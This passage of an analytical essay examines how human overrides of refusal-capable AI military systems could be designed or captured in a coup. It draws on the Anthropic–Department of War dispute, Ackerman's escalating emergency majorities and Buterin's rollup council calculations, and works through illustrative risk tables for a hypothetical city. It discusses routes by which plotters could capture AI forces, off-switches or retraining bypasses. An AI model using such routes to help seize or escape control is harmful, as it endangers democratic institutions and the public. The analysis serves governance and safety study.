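Replacing a vendor also takes time. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, although it had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using Claude. During those months, if only Claude could do a certain job, a refusal trained into it would work much like a veto. The government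 may therefore be unable to replace a vendor on the night of a rebellion, but a president who has spent two years planning to stay in power would have time to do so.

### What each argument can take from the dispute

Defenders of the rigidity argument can point to how quickly and roughly the government responded. It moved against the supplier within three days of the ultimatum, without the limits that a planned procedure might have set. Lin found no sign that the Department had seriously considered milder measures, although the first law required it to. Its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

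But the rigidity argument concerns vetoes that block something urgent, and Lin's order records no operation that the two restrictions stopped. The Department had worked under them for about two years and praised the product. Hegseth objected to the possibility of a refusal and to a company having any say. The argument between Michael and Anthropic was partly about exceptions, so the dispute also gives some reason to doubt that an override will satisfy a government that distrusts whoever controls it.

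The weakest-path argument fits the outcome better. The restrictions could constrain the Department only as long as it needed Anthropic, and it had other vendors. However carefully Anthropic had drafted the restrictions, the Department could have escaped them by switching vendors. But nobody captured an override or a vetoing system, and the Department maintained throughout that it wanted only lawful uses. The case therefore cannot show how well a veto that was built into the weapons and required every vendor's approval would withstand a government determined to remove it.

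The dispute also shows that a bypass can succeed even when it is highly public. The president announced this one on social media, former judges and retired officers filed briefs against it, and two courts examined it. None of this kept the restrictions in force, because no judge had the power to make the Department buy AI on Anthropic's terms. In the city, forty mechanics replacing B's chips would probably attract attention too, but that would protect parliament only if someone H could not dismiss had the power to stop them.

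## Designing an override for counterbalanced AI forces

Military writers often treat a human override as a safeguard in itself. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that authorised staff be able to reject or override any model's output, and that no output lead directly to the use of force. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, counts the power to override a system as part of meaningful human involvement. This is sensible when an officer uses the power to stop an attack that a model proposed, but it removes a veto when the officer overrules a model that refuses to take part in one.

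How much protection survives an override depends on who must agree to it, whether it can send vehicles out or only stop them, how long it takes, what it covers, when it ends and who finds out. Nobody has measured the risks of capture or wrong refusal for armed AI systems, so all the numbers for the city are illustrative.

### Who must agree

An override can replace the approval of A, B and C with fewer or more consents. Fewer are quicker to get but usually easier to capture. Adding consents improves protection only if the people who give them have separate loyalties.

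Judges are an obvious choice to sign an override, but a president may have appointed them. The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule note in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013) that when American judges disagree, the best single predictor of their votes is generally the party of the president who appointed them. They also describe critics who think American statutes are so numerous and vague that a judge can usually find one to authorise whatever the president did in an emergency. If the critics are right, requiring a court's signature might add little protection.

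A longer list of signatories can also block a justified override, because some of them may be dead, out of reach or undecided when the rebels arrive. If each of five officials independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing in time, all five will do so only 59 per cent of the time. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, recommends planning for an attack that stops the legislature from meeting, and cites Germany, where a joint committee of the two chambers can act instead. But a committee has fewer members to bribe or arrest, so a plotter who finds the full parliament too hard to control might stop it from meeting and target the committee. The committee therefore needs almost as much protection as the parliament.

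### When stopping a force helps a coup

Even an override that can only halt forces can be used in a coup, to halt the forces that would have defended parliament.

The danger is greatest under partition. Suppose a plotter has captured A, which runs the vehicles around parliament. B and C are loyal and could send their own vehicles against his. If he also controls an official with an off-switch for every force, he can halt B and C and leave A as the only armed force in the city. Under a concurrence rule, capturing A and the off-switch would not let him move any vehicles. He would still need soldiers or another force the rule did not cover.

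The off-switch can also save the city, since a loyal official could use it to halt A. Suppose plotters have a 0.1 chance each year of capturing each system and need two of the three to take the city. Without an off-switch, the yearly risk is 0.028. Giving an off-switch to an official with a 0.02 chance of capture adds a second route, in which the plotters capture one system and the official, then have the official halt the other two systems. They have a 0.243 chance of capturing exactly one system, so this route adds about 0.005 to the yearly risk.

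If a loyal official halts the captured forces in time in half the cases where plotters have two or more, the risk from the original route falls to about 0.014, and the total risk is about 0.019, lower than without the switch. The switch reduces the total risk if a loyal official would act in time in at least 18 per cent of those cases. But if the official had a 0.1 chance of capture, he would have to act in time in at least 96 per cent of them, so a badly guarded off-switch is probably worse than none.

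Limiting the switch would help. The official could be allowed to halt any one force on his own, but halting a second would require the same signatures as sending vehicles out. He could still stop A if a plotter had captured it. If the plotter had captured the official too, the official could halt B, but C would remain to oppose A.

Software projects limit their pause powers in similar ways. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes one rollup, Arbitrum One, where pausing the system requires a majority of the security council. The Superchain, a group of related rollups, has a central pause that expires automatically. Buterin would let any council member delay withdrawals by a week or two, so the others have time to meet and decide. People can usually wait that long for their money, but automatic expiry is much less reassuring when the pause applies to armed forces. South Korea's Assembly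 voted down martial law about two and a half hours after President Yoon declared it, so even a three-hour pause could cover the decisive part of a coup.

The same problem could arise between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a system of operating licences that would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing. This would nominally be a veto, but if a country's defences ran on those computers, using it could look much like the start of an attack. A veto covering only new kinds of training or much larger deployments would be harder to build, but it would leave existing defences running. The city could likewise have a switch that blocks new movements without disarming vehicles already defending parliament.

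### Delay, scope, expiry and publicity

A delay helps opponents only if they can act during it. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* calls for the most mature rollups to give users at least thirty days to withdraw their money before an unwanted change takes effect. The people of a city have no such exit, so an hour's notice helps parliament only if its members can meet or can call on a force that H does not command. The signatures should also come before the waiting period starts. Beanstalk's attacker borrowed his votes at the end of the waiting period, so nobody could see a majority forming.

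Any delay fails when a rebel column is twenty minutes away. One answer is to make the delay depend on how far the AI systems disagree. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* does this for rollups, with three checks on each result: a cryptographic proof, a calculation on secure hardware, and a period in which people can challenge the result. If the proof and the hardware both approve, the result is final at once. If only one does, the result becomes final after seven days, and only if the challenge process clearly supports it. In the city, E's key might work immediately when two of the three AI systems approve an order, and after an hour when only one does. A plotter who had captured E would then have to capture two of the AI systems as well or wait in public view.

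Limits on an override's scope can be physical as well as legal. Ackerman notes that a Roman dictator depended on the Senate for money and had no authority to start an offensive war. An override could similarly release only a third of the vehicles, with enough charge for six hours and no heavy weapons. These limits would be useless if the released vehicles could seize the depot where the others were charging. Limits might also exclude the crisis that actually happens, as when an override works only to defend parliament and the rebels go to the power station first.

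An expiry date can be too rigid. Ackerman criticises Poland's present constitution, under which a state of emergency can last ninety days and parliament can extend it only once, for sixty more. If the danger persists after that, the government must either give up its emergency powers or break the law, which he calls "an invitation to lawlessness".

An expiry date can also become a formality. A US president can renew a national emergency every year by himself. The law originally let Congress end one without his agreement, but the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress then changed the law so that the president could veto its decision, which Weitzman (2021) argues undermined the law's basic purpose. When Congress voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border in February 2019, he vetoed the resolution. An expiry date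 therefore makes H win parliament's support only if the override ends unless parliament renews it. If the override continues until parliament ends it, he only needs to keep parliament from acting.

The city's override would need a time limit far shorter than a Roman dictator's customary six months, since a coup can be over in a night. A six-hour limit would stop H from keeping the vehicles on the streets until the next election, but not from arresting the members of parliament in the first hour. The designers also have to decide what the vehicles do when the time is up, because if they just stop, they may block every road to parliament.

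Publicizing the key's use would alert a coup's opponents, but a full account could reveal the defenders' positions to the rebels. Ackerman addresses the same problem with terrorists, who can also read published information, and observes that much sensitive information loses its value within a week. The city could immediately announce that somebody had used the key and name the signatories, then publish the vehicles' routes later. H might still conceal why he needed the key, particularly if he would lose parliament's support by telling the truth.

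### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's proposal combines several of these properties. He wrote it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, expecting that terrorists would strike again and that governments would respond each time with more repressive laws. He wanted governments to be able to act quickly without emergency powers becoming permanent.

The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or for at most two weeks if it was not. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would need 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent for every two months thereafter. Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator".

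In a parliament of 300 members, the government would need 151 votes, then 180, 210 and finally 240. At the last stage, 61 members could end the emergency by withholding their votes. A government with a bare majority could keep its emergency powers for about three and a half months on its own votes. It could not let the emergency lapse and immediately declare another by simple majority, because the required majority would fall only as gradually as it had risen.

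Ackerman expects this to affect behaviour before the votes. A president who knows he will soon need the opposition's votes should use his powers more carefully. Legislators who supported the emergency at first can later vote against it without looking weak on terrorism. The governing party would also find it harder to campaign as the country's only protector, because its opponents would have voted for the emergency too.

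Requiring rising majorities gives the government a stronger reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing majority would choose the one it disliked least. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would report publicly within a year.

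South Africa has a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months, by simple majority. Every later extension needs a 60 per cent majority. Ackerman welcomes this but points out that one party could hold enough seats to meet that threshold alone. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 per cent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely. With a 70 per cent threshold, it would have needed fourteen votes from other parties.

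Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own solution. As the later article with Posner explains, Ackerman hoped that Congress would adopt much of his plan as an ordinary statute because the US Constitution is so hard to amend, but a simple majority can repeal a statute. If legislators panic after an attack, as Ackerman fears, they can repeal the limits as easily as they could have voted for unlimited powers. A power-seeking president would encourage them by calling the limits dangerous legalism.

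This is a serious objection to the statute, but it is weaker against a constitutional rule that a simple majority cannot repeal. The timing of Ackerman's escalator also helps. In the first weeks, when panic is greatest, the government needs only a simple majority and has little reason to repeal the law. By the time it needs 60 per cent, some of the fear may have passed. The escalator protects less against a disciplined party with 55 per cent of the seats, which could calmly repeal it in the third month.

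For the city, the main difficulty is that Ackerman gives the executive the most freedom at the start. He had in mind terrorist attacks on established democracies. He did not expect such attacks to threaten the state's survival, and he worried mainly that temporary powers would last too long. A coup with automated vehicles could succeed in the first week, when H needs nobody's approval. The escalator would suit a long rebellion if votes were held every few days instead of every two months, but the first order would still need the consent of people H does not control.

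### Buterin's calculation

Buterin asks how much power a human council should have over an automated system that might be wrong. In May 2025 he compared three ways of running a rollup to find the one with the lowest total chance of failure: a council that can overrule the proof system with four votes out of seven, a council that needs six out of eight, and no effective override.

He again assumes that each council member independently has a 10 per cent chance of being broken. He also assumes a single proof system that fails with probability *x*, and treats every failure as equally bad.

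A four-of-seven council has full control, so its own 0.27 per cent chance of failing is the rollup's total risk, however good the proof system is. With no override, the rollup fails whenever the proof system does, so its risk is *x*. A six-of-eight council can fail in two ways. The proof system may be wrong while at least three members are broken, which leaves too few to correct it, or at least six may be broken and impose a wrong result themselves:

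risk with six of eight = 0.0381*x* + 0.0000234

| Chance that the proof system fails (*x*) | Four of seven | Six of eight | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

On these assumptions, the four-of-seven council is best if the proof system fails more than about 7.1 per cent of the time, and removing the override is best only if it fails less than about 0.0024 per cent of the time. Between those points, the six-of-eight council is best. Buterin concludes that new rollups should almost never start with simple-majority control, but warns against removing the council too early, especially if this takes effort away from improving the proof system.

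The lower end of this range depends heavily on the council members' independence. Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance that somebody coerces or hacks the whole six-of-eight council at once. The city would then do better without the override if the proof system fails less than about 0.52 per cent of the time, a threshold more than 200 times the original 0.0024 per cent. Buterin recognises this risk, but his formula does not include it.

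Each of the three AI systems has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an order, so together they block about 6 per cent of lawful orders. If the city put 6 per cent into Buterin's formula, it would choose the six-of-eight council. But the formula treats every failure as equally bad, and a takeover could be much worse than one wrong refusal. It also compares single decisions, although a wrong refusal matters to the city mainly in a crisis and plotters may try to capture the override in any year.

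### Putting both risks on one scale

Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* collects arguments that critics from Alexander Hamilton to Robert Jackson have made against constitutional precautions. They argue that a precaution may fail, create greater dangers elsewhere, or even cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The vetoes and the override are both precautions that carry these risks.

To compare the two, the city can estimate the average yearly loss from each. If the override would correct every wrong refusal, it is worth adding when:

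yearly chance of a crisis × chance of a wrong refusal × loss from it > added yearly capture risk × loss from a takeover

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis each year and a 6 per cent chance that the vetoes wrongly block the response. The chance of a harmful wrong block is then 0.3 per cent a year. If a takeover would be ten times as bad as a wrong block, the override must add less than 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk of capture.

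The limit depends on how the city compares the losses. If a takeover would be a hundred times as bad as a wrong refusal, the limit falls to 0.00003. If a wrong refusal would let rebels seize the country, the two losses are about equal and the limit rises to 0.003. On the earlier figures, a six-of-eight council with truly independent members would add about 0.00002, low enough in all three cases. A four-of-seven council would add 0.0027, which is acceptable only when the losses are about equal.

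Nobody could verify risks this small from experience. A risk of 0.0003 a year means one takeover in about 3,300 years. At that rate, we would expect fewer than two takeovers even in De Bruin's dataset, which covers 110 countries over about half a century. The formula therefore cannot show that a carefully designed override is safe enough.

It is better at ruling out bad overrides. A key with a 0.02 chance of capture exceeds the limit by a factor of 67. If a takeover were ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, the city would need a crisis every year and a wrong refusal in a fifth of them to justify the key. The estimates could be wrong by a large factor without changing the decision to reject it.

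### Replacing an improvised bypass

The calculation so far assumes that without an override, nobody could get around the vetoes. Defenders of the rigidity argument would reject this. Suppose they are right, and H's ministry keeps a team of engineers who can retrain the AI systems at short notice. Suppose also that plotters have a 0.02 chance each year of capturing this bypass.

The legislature now considers a planned override with a 0.005 chance of capture. This is about seventeen times the limit of 0.0003, so it would normally be a bad idea. But if the ministry gives up the more dangerous bypass in exchange, the total capture risk falls by about 0.015, and the planned override would be worth adopting even if no crisis ever came.

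If the bypass remains, plotters can use either route. The two together carry a risk of about 0.0249, which is 0.0049 more than the bypass alone, so the planned override still fails the test. The override may also bring little benefit, since the ministry can already correct a wrong refusal with the bypass.

Some bypass will always exist, but the legislature does not have to remove it completely. If the planned override corrects the wrong refusals that the bypass left uncorrected, it is worth adopting once the risk from the bypass falls from 0.02 to about 0.015. The ministry could reduce the risk this much by giving up its power to approve new models by itself, or by requiring more people to take part in changing a model.

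If the government gets the override before it gives up its bypass, it has less reason to give up the bypass and could keep the engineers as insurance. The legislature could instead keep the key inactive until independent inspectors had tried and failed to move the vehicles using the bypass. The inspectors would have to repeat the test after every major update.

### Three forces and three possible rules

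Suppose the capital has three AI-run forces, each with its own commander and an AI system from a different developer. H is now the head of state. The city is choosing between no override, a key that H can use alone, and a joint key that the legislature, a court and any two of the three commanders must use together.

Under the concurrence rule, plotters need all three AI systems and still have a 0.001 chance each year of capturing them. A wrong refusal in a crisis counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a takeover as a loss of 10. The crisis rate is still 5 per cent and the refusal rate is still 6 per cent.

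Each year there is a 0.02 chance that H will use his key to seize power or that somebody else will capture the key. For the joint key, plotters have a 0.05 chance of controlling the legislature, 0.1 for the court and 0.1 for each commander. If all these events are independent, the plotters have a 0.028 chance of controlling at least two commanders and a 0.00014 chance of capturing the joint key.

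The joint key will not always work in time. If the legislature agrees in time in 90 per cent of real crises, and the court and each commander do so in 95 per cent, the key works in about 85 per cent of them.

| Rule, with concurrence (illustrative figures) | Yearly loss from wrong refusals | Yearly loss from takeovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.0030 | 0.0100 | 0.0130 |
| Head of state's key | 0 | 0.2098 | 0.2098 |
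| Joint key | 0.0005 | 0.0114 | 0.0119 |
| Joint key, legislature controlled by H | 0.0005 | 0.0380 | 0.0385 |

H's key is by far the worst choice. It prevents every wrong refusal, but makes the expected loss about sixteen times as large as it would be with no override. The joint key is slightly better than no override, reducing the expected loss by about 9 per cent.

That small advantage disappears if the signatories are not independent. If H's party controls the legislature and votes as he tells it, plotters working with him need only the court and two commanders. The total loss with the joint key is then almost three times as large as with no override. The legislature's signature should therefore require votes from the opposition, as Ackerman's higher majorities usually would. Even then, the key would be worth having only if the chance that H controlled all the signatories at once stayed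 below about one in 9,000 a year, which few constitutions could guarantee.

Under partition, a lawful order fails only if the local system refuses it, which happens 2 per cent of the time. The override can therefore save less, and the highest acceptable risk of its capture falls from 0.0003 to 0.0001, or about 0.000085 after allowing for the times when the joint key would not work. The joint key's capture risk is 0.00014, which is too high under partition, although it was acceptable under concurrence.

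A key is also more dangerous under partition because it can undo the partition. If it gives one person command of all three forces, a plotter who captures it no longer has to worry that the other two will resist. A safer override would only let a neighbouring force enter a district where the local one had wrongly refused to act. The third force would stay under its own commander.

Partition is still more dangerous on these numbers, since plotters are 28 times as likely to capture at least two forces as all three. The comparison somewhat overstates partition's danger, because capturing two forces does not guarantee victory over the third, and De Bruin found that coups fail more often against rulers who counterbalance. The city could also combine the designs by letting each force patrol its own district alone, but requiring all three AI systems to agree before a force enters parliament's grounds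 or crosses into another district. An override would then have to cover only those movements.

### The ruler's own calculation

A ruler who fears a coup is the person most likely to build three counterbalanced forces. He usually wants control of the override too, since forces that can refuse him might fail to protect him. Forethought expects even heads of state with no plan to seize power to press for AI systems that obey them, because obedient systems are useful for ordinary goals.

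H can correctly apply the same formula as the city and reach the opposite answer. Suppose nearly all of the 0.02 risk from his key is the chance of him using it to stay in power unlawfully, and the chance of someone else stealing it is only 0.0001. The city counts both as takeovers, so its expected loss from the key is about 0.2 units a year. H counts only the theft, an expected loss of 0.001 units. The key would reduce his loss from wrong refusals by 0.003 units, so he has good reason to want it.

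Vermeule's criticism of Ackerman also applies here, because a proposal for a joint key has to explain why a ruler who wants sole control would accept one. Forethought suggests that even powerful leaders should support protections if they do not know who will benefit from a future coup. That is more plausible before anyone has built the forces than after H commands them. A legislature could also delay the rule until after the next election, so that no party can be sure who will be head of state when it takes effect.

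Some countries have adopted strict emergency rules after suffering under loose ones. Ackerman attributes the limits in Poland and South Africa partly to each country's experience of long emergencies in the 1980s. A legislature that pays for the forces has some power even without such an experience, because it can refuse to buy vehicles that accept a single key.

The design would also have to protect the people who hold the joint key. If H can dismiss a force commander who refuses to sign and appoint another the same evening, the requirement for two commanders will delay him by a few hours at most. A new commander could have no vote on the override for his first six months, unless the opposition had approved his appointment.
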